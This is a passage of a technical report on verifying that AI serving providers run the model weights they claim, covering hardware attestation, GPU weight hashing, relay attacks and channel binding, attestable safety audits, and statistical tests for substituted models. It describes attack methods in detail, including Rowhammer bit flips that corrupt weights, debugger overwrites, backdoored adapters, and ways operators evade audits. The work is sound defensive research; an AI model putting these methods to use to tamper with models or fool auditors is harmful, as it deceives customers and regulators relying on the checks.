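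Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist this kind of attack. Research systems often exclude such attacks too. Chantasantitam and colleagues, for example, exclude devices on the memory bus and physical swapping of GPUs. This leaves a serious gap for model serving, because the operator whom the customer wants to check often has access to the hardware.

When vendors fix a flaw in firmware or microcode, they can revoke the affected version, and verifiers then reject reports from machines that have not updated. Imamura notes that certificates issued earlier under the revoked version also fail, so someone has to reissue them on an updated machine. Revocation helps less against physical extraction, because an update doesn't remove the attacker's access to the memory bus, and the vendor cannot revoke an individual stolen key until it learns of the theft.

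The machine's physical location matters more than the formal guarantees suggest. Imamura's advice to host audits with a neutral party also applies to serving models. Large cloud providers are natural candidates because an interested party would struggle to get into their data centres. An attestation report from a machine in an independent provider's data centre is better evidence than an identical report from the model company's own building, but the report does not normally show who has physical access to the machine.

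According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report on securing weights requires protected environments for the most dangerous models to withstand physical attacks. Products whose makers exclude such attacks from their threat models do not meet that requirement on their own, so operators who use them also need guards, locked racks and control over who handles the servers.

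## Weights after loading: host memory and accelerator memory

After the last file check, a server may run for weeks on the copy of the weights in accelerator memory. That copy's hash usually differs from the shard file's, even if nobody has tampered with the weights, because the loader changes the bytes during loading.

### One tensor on its way to two GPUs

Suppose a shard contains a two-by-two tensor with rows (1.0, 0.5) and (−2.0, 0.75). The file stores it in BF16, a two-byte number format common for weights. The operator has configured the server to use FP16, another two-byte format that divides its bits differently between range and precision, and to split tensors by column across two GPUs.

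| Where the numbers are | Bytes | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| In the file, as BF16 | 80 3f 00 3f 00 c0 40 3f | 1.0, 0.5, −2.0, 0.75 |
| After conversion to FP16 | 00 3c 00 38 00 c0 00 3a | 1.0, 0.5, −2.0, 0.75 |
| On GPU 0 | 00 3c 00 c0 | 1.0, −2.0 |
| On GPU 1 | 00 38 00 3a | 0.5, 0.75 |
| Alternatively, as one-byte integers | 40 20 81 30 | about 1.008, 0.504, −2.000, 0.756 |

The conversion to FP16 keeps all four numbers exactly, but only −2.0 has the same bytes in both formats, so the hash changes even though the model has not. GPU 0 then holds the first and third numbers, so its memory isn't a contiguous piece of the converted tensor.

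The last row shows quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. Here the loader divides each number by a common scale of 2/127 and rounds to a whole number. This changes the model slightly and hides small differences between files. If somebody had changed 0.5 to 0.505 in the shard, the file's hash would differ, but the quantised bytes would be the same because both numbers become 32.

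Quantising at startup takes a single setting. Unsloth's *LoRA Hot Swapping Guide* gives an example command that starts vLLM on Llama-3.1-8B with `--quantization fp8`, which uses one byte per parameter, compared with about two in the original files.

### What to measure instead

The bytes in GPU memory are the output of a calculation:

```
GPU memory = load(input files, loader code, settings)
```

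A verifier who trusts all three inputs doesn't need a hash of the output. The earlier sections covered the input files. The loader's code includes the serving program, the Python modules and libraries that convert the numbers, and the GPU driver. A different version of a quantisation library may round differently, so the reference values must identify exact versions.

The settings are the hardest part to verify on an ordinary server. Operators often pass the number format, the quantisation method and the number of GPUs as command-line arguments or environment variables, and IMA hashes neither. An operator can move these settings into a file that an IMA rule covers, but the verifier then has to know that the server ignores settings from anywhere else. A confidential VM handles this better if its launch measurement covers the configuration, as in Tinfoil's design.

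### Adapters and weight updates

The description above covers startup, but some servers also accept new weights while running. In vLLM, a client can send the name and path of a LoRA adapter to the `/v1/load_lora_adapter` endpoint, and the server loads the adapter without restarting. The operator must first set the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to `True`, which the documentation warns against doing in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. With the same variable set, the plugins described in vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* fetch adapters on demand from a local directory or from Hugging Face.

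vLLM opens such an adapter as a file, so IMA logs it if a rule covers the directory. A rule limited to the weights disk misses an adapter that a plugin has downloaded to a cache elsewhere. In a confidential VM, the hash that the startup code recorded doesn't cover later adapters either, unless the server hashes each one and extends a run-time register before using it.

Hashing an adapter would take almost no time. Red Hat (2026) puts a typical adapter at 1–2% of the model's size. For a model of 500 million parameters, that is 10 to 20 MB at two bytes per parameter, which one core can hash in about 0.02 seconds. Red Hat also reproduced an attack with a backdoored adapter, using vLLM on a desktop GPU. The test used invented data, and the tool for leaking it only wrote to a local file.

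The base model's weights can be updated without a file. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often run it in a serving program and refresh its weights between rounds of training. SGLang, another open-source server, has an interface that lets the training program send new values for named tensors to the running model. IMA has no file to measure, so its log still lists the original shards with their approved hashes. A service that doesn't need this interface should run a build without it, which a verifier can recognise by its hash.

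### Writing to memory directly

Root can change weights in host memory without an official interface, using the same debugger attack that Gedela and Yaswanth used on their game. The change affects the model only while the weights in host memory are still in use, which is the case during loading, on machines where the processor and accelerator share memory, and when the server keeps part of the model off the GPU.

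Once the weights are on the GPU, changing the host's copy has no effect. An attacker's easiest way to change the weights is probably to attach a debugger to the serving process, which already has GPU access, and make it overwrite its own tensors. IMA may log the hash of the debugger, an ordinary system tool, but not what somebody did with it. Spoczynski and Melara list other routes, including malicious devices that write to GPU memory over the bus and memory bugs such as buffer overflows.

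### Bit flips

On some GPUs, a user without special privileges can change another user's weights through an attack called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in cells arranged in rows. The attacker's program reads certain rows so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips a bit there, without writing to the victim's memory.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Error correction was off. They attacked four of the memory's banks and produced eight flips, with at least one in each bank. The attack on a model assumes that attacker and victim take turns on the same GPU:

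1. The attacker finds a vulnerable bit in memory that the attacker has allocated.
2. The attacker frees the piece of memory containing that bit.
3. The victim loads a model. The memory manager in the experiment reuses freed memory at once, so some of the model's weights land on the vulnerable bit.
4. The attacker reads the neighbouring rows rapidly and flips it.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the bit's position. In the example above, the bytes 00 38 on GPU 1 represent 0.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes them to 00 78, which represents 32,768.

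The attack was tested on five image-recognition models in FP16. One flip in that position reduced their average accuracy from 71% to 0.08%, and the most accurate model, ResNet50, fell from 80% to 0.08%. These are the worst results of 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different weight. But eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the accuracy on average. Two other flips, in less important bits, changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

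An operator would soon notice a model that gets nearly everything wrong, so this attack is closer to sabotage than to substitution. Subtler changes are possible in principle. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips to plant backdoors in models. They found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

#### Newer attacks

*GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips on the same model of GPU to alter page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can access. This gave an unprivileged user elevated privileges. An attacker who gains root on the host can use any of the methods in the previous section.

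The number of flips also rose sharply. GPU memory tracks heavily read rows and refreshes their neighbours, so attackers read decoy rows to overwhelm the tracker. Earlier GPU attacks read the decoys about as often as the rows that do the damage. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read the damaging rows much more often. This produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack, and about 377,000 on an RTX A5000.

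At these rates, error-correcting code (ECC) is no longer enough. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a group, probably of 16 bytes, and detect two. Three flips in the same group can pass as valid data. With ECC off, the GPUThor tests found 387 groups with two flips and 2 groups with three flips across four GPU models.

On an A6000 with ECC on, researchers caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting the error, and programs can use the corrupted data during that delay. The researchers used the delay to gain elevated privileges despite ECC.

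#### NVIDIA's advice

In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to enable ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). Lin, Qu and Saileshwar had found that ECC slowed machine learning programs on their A6000 by 3–10% and reduced its usable memory by about 6.5%.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. A summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, says that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". NVIDIA now also recommends:

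- hardware isolation that limits which host memory the GPU can reach (an IOMMU)
- data-centre products where security matters most
- monitoring for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets
- a review of who shares GPUs with whom

A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to control of the host. However, the GPUThor attack assumes that the IOMMU is on, so operators cannot rely on that setting alone either.

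Large language models face less immediate risk than one would expect from these numbers. The attacks so far require the attacker to run programs on a GPU with GDDR6 memory, whereas the largest models mostly run on data-centre GPUs that one operator controls. A small model on a shared workstation GPU is much more exposed.

### Hashing on the accelerator

Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU would cover everything that can go wrong on the way there, including a disk that returns different data on the second read, an altered staging buffer or a loader that bypasses the page cache. Spoczynski and Melara's 2025 design does this on Intel GPUs with SHA-256 and SHA-384. It divides the model into pieces, hashes them in parallel and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. If a model spans several GPUs, each hashes its own part, and the GPUs exchange hashes directly to compute the root.

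Spoczynski and Melara claim that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Elsewhere they claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would be over 1,000 GB per second. They give no measurements for either claim, and their "Performance Results" section is empty. They put the bandwidth between host and GPU at 32 GB per second, so transferring 100 GB would take at least three seconds.

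The published code also does not fully implement the design. Its loading function reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then calls PyTorch, a common machine learning library, to read the file from disk again. The model is loaded from this second read, which is not hashed, so the gap between measurement and use that the design was meant to remove remains. The code marks the file as verified without comparing the hash with a reference value, unless the caller supplies signing keys.

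#### Measured speeds from Sentry

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes tensors after they are loaded into GPU memory, so the bytes hashed are the bytes the model will use. The loader scatters the tensors across that memory. The simplest solution is to copy them into one contiguous block before hashing, but this needs as much extra memory as the model itself. *Sentry*'s best method leaves the tensors in place and uses a lookup table to assign each thread an 8 kB block to hash. For GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB in the paper's tests, this method needed 54 MB of extra memory.

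Using SHA-256 on an RTX A6000, their methods were between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as the processor. On an A100, they were 52 times as fast for GPT2-XL. The headline speedup of 269 times is for SHA3, which runs slower on the processor because the processor has special instructions for SHA-256 but not for SHA3. If the processor hashes 1 GB per second with SHA-256, a GPU that is 30 times as fast hashes 30 GB per second.

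Sentry produced identical hashes on four different GPU models, which a publisher needs in order to sign one value for all users. The publisher and the user must still load the model in the same number format, because Sentry hashes the tensors after loading. Splitting tensors across GPUs raises the same problem, and Gan and Ghodsi tested only models that fit on one GPU.

Their threat model covers tampering before the weights reach the GPU. It assumes that the user's own machine is trustworthy, so it excludes an operator who wants to mislead customers. Such an operator could hash the approved model and serve another one, or report the expected hash without computing it.

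### Connecting a confidential VM to the accelerator

An outsider has reason to trust a hash computed on a GPU only if something trustworthy confirms how the GPU computed it. In Spoczynski and Melara's framework, that confirmation depends on TDX Connect, the future Intel hardware link mentioned earlier. Their table lists hardware attestation only for machines with TDX Connect.

TDX Connect extends the protection of a confidential VM to devices such as GPUs, so that the VM and the device can exchange data directly over a secure channel. Intel announced that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect and expected the necessary software later in 2025. NVIDIA planned to support it in its Blackwell GPUs. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* listed TDX Connect among planned additions to TDX for which Intel had given no availability dates.

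On 18 November 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reported an "industry-first demonstration" of TDISP, the standard behind TDX Connect, with Azure Boost, Microsoft's networking and storage hardware. The processor hardware had therefore shipped by late 2026, but these announcements don't show a GPU attached this way in a service that customers could buy.

GPU attestation works without this link. Duddu and He ran their system in a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. Without the link, the VM and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, which reduces transfer speed. NVIDIA reports that inference on its Blackwell GPUs still reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Loading is likely to slow down more, because it consists mostly of transfers.

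### What GPU attestation covers

An attestable GPU contains a private signing key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. As NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains, the GPU signs a report on its own state, and a verification service checks both this report and the confidential VM's report against reference values. The GPU's report covers its identity, firmware and configuration, including whether confidential mode is on. It does not contain a hash of the weights in GPU memory.

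According to NVIDIA, a VM typically completes attestation once, at startup, before it receives secrets such as the key that decrypts the model. The GPU therefore signs its report before it holds any weights.

The evidence about the weights is therefore indirect. The VM's measurements show which software loaded the model and, with a startup hash or a dm-verity root hash, which files it used. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode received the data and that the host cannot read or change it there. If software inside the VM accepts a new adapter or a weight update, neither the VM's measurements nor the GPU's report changes.

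Confidential mode also blocks the demonstrated attack on another tenant's model, because it assigns each GPU to a single VM. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar left other Rowhammer attacks in that mode for future work.

### Hashing the weights again and again

A server could keep hashing its weights while it runs. Spoczynski and Melara's example monitoring command repeats the check every 30 seconds. In Zhu and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each GPU held 217 GB. At an assumed 30 GB per second, one hashing pass over that would take about 7 seconds.

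| Time between checks | Share of GPU time, if hashing occupies the whole GPU |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 24% |
| 10 minutes | 1.2% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% |

Checking every 30 seconds would add too much overhead for most services, but checking every ten minutes is acceptable. In-place hashing would also need about 1.4 GB of extra memory per GPU if its memory use scales proportionally from the figure for Gan and Ghodsi's largest model.

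Repeated hashing detects any change that lasts until the next pass, including a weight update, an overwritten layer or a single flipped bit. A check every ten minutes catches a change that lasts five minutes only about half the time. Hashing a random 1% of the blocks at each pass would take less computation, but each pass would have only a 1% chance of finding a single flipped bit.

The reference hash must come from a trusted load of the same files with the same settings, and it must cover adapters, which servers may keep in a separate part of memory. An outsider can rely on the result only if the hashing program runs inside a confidential VM, because a root user on an ordinary server can replace that program too.

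Other data in GPU memory also affects answers. vLLM keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed, known as the KV cache, and reuses them for later requests that begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each cached block after the model writes it and again whenever a request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights, which repairs the cache only if the weights are intact.

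*SILK* (2026) checks data as the accelerator reads it, much as dm-verity does for a disk. Such checks usually rely on a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. If each tag covers a large block, the accelerator has to hold a lot of data and wait for the check before it can start computing, while smaller blocks mean fetching many more tags. *SILK* avoids some of this overhead by placing check bits in the lowest bits of the weights, and it adjusts the rounding to limit the loss of accuracy. It is an accelerator design, so an operator could not install it on an existing GPU.

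## From attested weights to the answer a user receives

Suppose an operator has two servers. Server A is a confidential VM that loads the approved model and produces a correct attestation report. Server B runs a cheaper model and answers customers. When a customer's program requests evidence from B, B forwards the request to A and returns A's report as its own.

Security researchers call this a relay attack. A nonce does not stop it, because machine A makes a fresh report containing the customer's nonce. TPM quotes have the same weakness. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) points out that the attacker may own both machines. The attacker may also be an intruder. *PRA-TLS* considers a version in which a compromised program forwards the request to a machine that has the expected software.

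### Putting the connection's key into the signed evidence

The usual remedy, channel binding, ties the evidence to the encrypted connection that carries the answers. Web services encrypt connections with a protocol called TLS, in which the server proves that it holds the private key matching its public key. With channel binding, the exchange goes like this:

1. Server A generates a key pair in its protected memory.
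2. It puts a hash of the public key into the report data, which the hardware signs together with the measurements.
3. The client opens a connection and compares the key that the server uses with the key in the report.
4. The client sends its request only if the two match.

Server B can forward A's report, but it cannot use A's key, because the private half never leaves A. If B presents its own key, the client detects that it doesn't match the report and stops. If B passes the encrypted traffic on to A, A answers the client and B cannot read or change anything.

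*TEE Anchor* (2026) warns that designs signing only a nonce are open to attack. An attacker can connect to the genuine machine, take the session information from its report and reuse it in a separate connection to the customer. If the report covers the server's certificate, the attacker needs the matching private key or the hardware's signing key, and stealing either should require a physical attack. The paper therefore proposes adding proof that the machine belongs to an organisation that can keep intruders away from it.

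A server may keep one certificate key for months, but in TLS it also creates a new value, called a key share, for each connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) binds the evidence to the key share instead of the certificate key. The client hashes the key share it received and compares the result with the hash in the evidence, so evidence made for any other connection fails. The VM must attest only key shares from its own active connections. Otherwise, another machine could send its key share to the VM and obtain evidence for it.

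Goldman, Perez and Sailer addressed the problem of binding attestation to a secure channel at IBM in *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (2006), two years after Sailer's group published IMA's design. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) mentions slower connections and dependence on one manufacturer's hardware as drawbacks of channel binding.

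### One client check at Tinfoil

Tinfoil, whose VMs have the root hash of the weights under their launch measurement, documents what its client software does before it sends a prompt:

1. It fetches an attestation document from the VM, containing the signed measurements and the VM's public TLS key.
2. It checks the document's certificates back to AMD's root certificate, a copy of which is built into the client.
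3. It fetches the signed record of the published release, checks it against Sigstore, and compares the published measurement with the VM's.
4. It opens a TLS connection and compares the server's key with the key in the document. If they differ, it sends nothing.

Tinfoil's caching servers can supply the documents for steps 1 to 3. Nobody has to trust these servers, because they can withhold a document but cannot forge one. Browsers do not let a web page check the TLS key, so a client running in a browser encrypts the prompt itself with another attested key. A server in between can then handle billing without reading the prompt.

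The machine that passes these checks is a router, which runs in its own confidential VM and forwards each request to a separate model server. If checking ended at the router, the customer would face the relay problem again at the connection between the router and the model server. The router therefore performs similar checks on every model server. It verifies the hardware report, compares the measurement with the model's published release, and then accepts only connections that use the attested key.

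The list that matches each model name to its code repository is compiled into the router's program, so changing the list changes the router's measurement. Tinfoil's unprotected systems supply only the addresses of model servers. If an operator added the address of server B, the router would reject it.

Each reply includes the name of the model server that produced it, and the router publishes a list of the servers it has accepted. Model servers restrict incoming connections, so customers may not be able to check them directly and therefore depend on the router's code. The router accepts the latest release for each model, so it would accept a public release with different weights, as would a client that does the same.

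### A proof for each answer

A client check gives the customer no proof to show anyone else. TLS protects the answer with a key that both ends hold, so the customer could have forged a recorded answer. A signature on each answer solves this.

Duddu and He provide such signatures in Trusted Model Environment, which hashes the model's weights once at startup. For each request, a script in the VM signs

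```
proof = Sign(H(system prompt, input evidence, model evidence, output), nonce)
```

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model. The input evidence is a signed hash of the private data, and the model evidence is a signed hash of the weights and adapter.

A verifier traces the certificates back to Intel and NVIDIA, checks the nonce, and recomputes the hashes of whatever they can see, such as their own question and the answer. To check a secret system prompt, they need a hash that its owner published beforehand. If everything matches, they may conclude that the attested software processed this input with this model and these instructions, and released this output.

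That conclusion depends on the software. The script hashes the inputs and the output after the model has finished, and the signature contains no independent evidence that the attested weights produced that output. If the approved software had a bug that sent some requests to the wrong model, its signatures would still be valid.

Trusted Model Environment also uses a second model to check each answer for private details, and a third step rewrites any answer where the check finds them. The check and the rewrite each produce a proof that includes the proof of the original answer. In the tests, Qwen3-8B did the checking and rewriting. A user who asked Ministral-8B a question might therefore read text written by Qwen3-8B, and would learn this only by examining the last proof. The user also cannot recompute the hash in the original proof, because the hash covers the original answer, which is withheld.

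In the application where users ask questions about a private document, measurement and hardware signatures added only 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. The VM can also cover several users' answers with one signature over the root of a small Merkle tree. With four users, the third user needs only the fourth user's hash and the combined hash of the first two to check that the signature covers their answer.

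This kind of evidence can settle disputes. In the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, which covers whole chat sessions, the person who requested the computation can pass the evidence to a regulator who took no part in it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for every grant application that a public agency scores with a model. The record holds a hash of the file the applicant sent and a hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, so an auditor can check whether the agency dropped a paragraph before scoring. Bicakci stresses that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

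### Linking a safety test to the deployed model

Evidence about quality has to come from testing, and a hash can connect the test to the service. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for this a year before Imamura's similarly named proposal. It has three parts, each of which runs in protected hardware:

- **Prepare.** The developer may have the system quantise the model. The hardware signs the hashes of the original and the quantised version together.
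- **Audit.** The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the auditor supplies encrypted test code and questions. The system runs the test and signs the result with the hashes of the model, code and questions. It then publishes this statement in a public log.
- **Inference.** A protected server fetches the signed statements from the log and loads the model. If the model's hash differs from the audited one, the server stops. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

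Because the questions stay secret, the developer cannot train the model on them. The user gets an answer tied to a test score, and can send a harmful answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected hardware, without a GPU. Memory limits forced them to use a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, including a knowledge test called MMLU.

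| | Protected, 4 processor cores | Unprotected, 4 processor cores | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Protected cores cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of unprotected cores. The paper's introduction also gives a cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for the unprotected processor. By the figures in the table, the protected version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

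Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using protected GPUs could cut it to about fivefold. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how protection affects an NVIDIA H100 running vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once.

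#### Where quantisation breaks the link

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the quantised model and deploy the original, using the signed statement from the prepare step to link the two. That statement proves that one file came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In their tests, the quantised version scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, though part of the gap may come from a different context size. A quantised model could also differ from the original in safety, which MMLU does not measure.

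If the developer audits the original weight file but deploys a quantised version, the hashes differ and the inference server does not load it. This is the right outcome, and the developer can fix the mismatch by auditing the quantised file.

Quantisation at startup is the dangerous case because the files the server loads still match the audited hashes, but nobody has tested the quantised model that answers users. An audit certificate therefore has to state the number format, and the deployed server's measurements have to cover its settings. Both also have to cover the system prompt and the chat template, which affect how the model behaves in a safety test.

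The audit and the service also need to use the same kind of hash. If the audit lists file hashes but the service reports a dm-verity root hash, somebody has to build the disk image from the audited files and publish both values together.

### Testing the answers from outside

If a provider publishes no evidence, customers can judge the model only by its answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

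#### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a standard statistical one. An auditor collects answers from the service and answers from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could come from the same source. To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates

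```
distance = agreement within the service's answers
         + agreement within the reference answers
         − 2 × agreement between the two sets
```

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also agree at 20 on average, the distance is zero. If they agree at only 17, it is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the two sets, split them at random many times, and count how often the distance is at least 6.

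In simulations, the test had the model continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, an average of ten times each. Its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing a model that used 16-bit numbers from one that used 32-bit numbers.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. The answers from one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. A flag does not prove that the provider swapped the model, because different sampling settings or a software error can also change the answers. Perplexity's answers looked less varied than the reference answers, which would fit a change in sampling.

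#### Evasion and false alarms

A provider can evade this test by cheating only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised 70-billion-parameter Llama model into answers from the original. With 20% quantised answers, the test flagged the mixture hardly more often than it would flag an honest provider. Repeated or well-known prompts also reveal an audit, so a provider can send those to the genuine model.

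*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second weakness by using ordinary user prompts and sending each only once. The auditor draws 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the model, then scores every answer, including the service's, based on how unlikely its words are under the local model. If the service's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.30. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts.

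This rank test generally beat Gao and colleagues' test on 4-bit models, but neither reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was also less prone to misleading results. Gao and colleagues' test flagged a Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the share of tests that flagged it fell to 21%.

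Both tests only compare patterns over many answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks that use a random seed shared by the provider and the auditor, but those checks need the provider's cooperation.

#### The tests of 2026

Honest providers differ in temperature (how random the choice of words is), hidden system prompts and penalties for repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test that tolerates these differences. It works in three steps:

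1. For each answer, it calculates how much more surprising the words are to the claimed model than that model's own words would typically be, in standard deviations.
2. It finds the single temperature at which these scores average out to about zero, since an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

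On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the test's highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. The two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected 10% substitution on short answers. Mei and colleagues made those adjustments, so the comparison may favour their method, but they also tried Gao and colleagues' test with ten answers per prompt and got the same result.

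The test has to tolerate some variation in settings. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the honest settings, it flagged the model developer's own endpoint as dishonest 27% of the time. But this tolerance also weakens the test, because the researchers counted some low-precision versions as honest too, and most 4-bit endpoints passed on short answers.

The test worked worst when the substitute was an older release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform replaced Qwen3.8-27B on long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with the older model answering a quarter of the requests.

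*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a test with 80 requests. The test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small temperature change 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time after a large change in reasoning effort, which an honest provider might well make.

### What each kind of evidence catches

| Situation | Signed measurements | Tests of the answers |
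|---|---|---|
| The provider publishes no evidence | Nothing to check | Work if the auditor has a reference copy |
| An older release answers | The hash differs | Often miss it |
| A substitute answers 5% of requests | Key binding excludes it on a checked connection | Detection ranged from 0% to 96% with 200 requests |
| The server quantises approved files at startup | The hash matches, unless the evidence covers the settings | Catch some 4-bit models, rarely 8-bit ones |
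| The operator adds a hidden system prompt | Missed if only the weights are measured | Usually catch it |
| Somebody overwrites weights in memory | No change | Catch large changes |
| A stolen hardware key signs a false report | The report passes | Still work |
| The model is secret | Shows only that the hash stays the same | Need a trusted endpoint for comparison |

For closed models, an auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes fingerprints from reference endpoints for models such as Claude and GPT. "Relay" here means a reseller, not a relay attack. Comparing a reseller's service with the reference can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a change made by the developer.

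An auditor can also run a statistical test on an attested service, which takes few resources and might reveal a forged report or quantisation at startup. But the result covers only the auditor's own requests. An operator who recognises the auditor's account can send its requests to the approved model and everyone else's to another, even if the auditor's prompts look ordinary. Key binding avoids this weakness because each customer's software checks the connection that carries that customer's requests.
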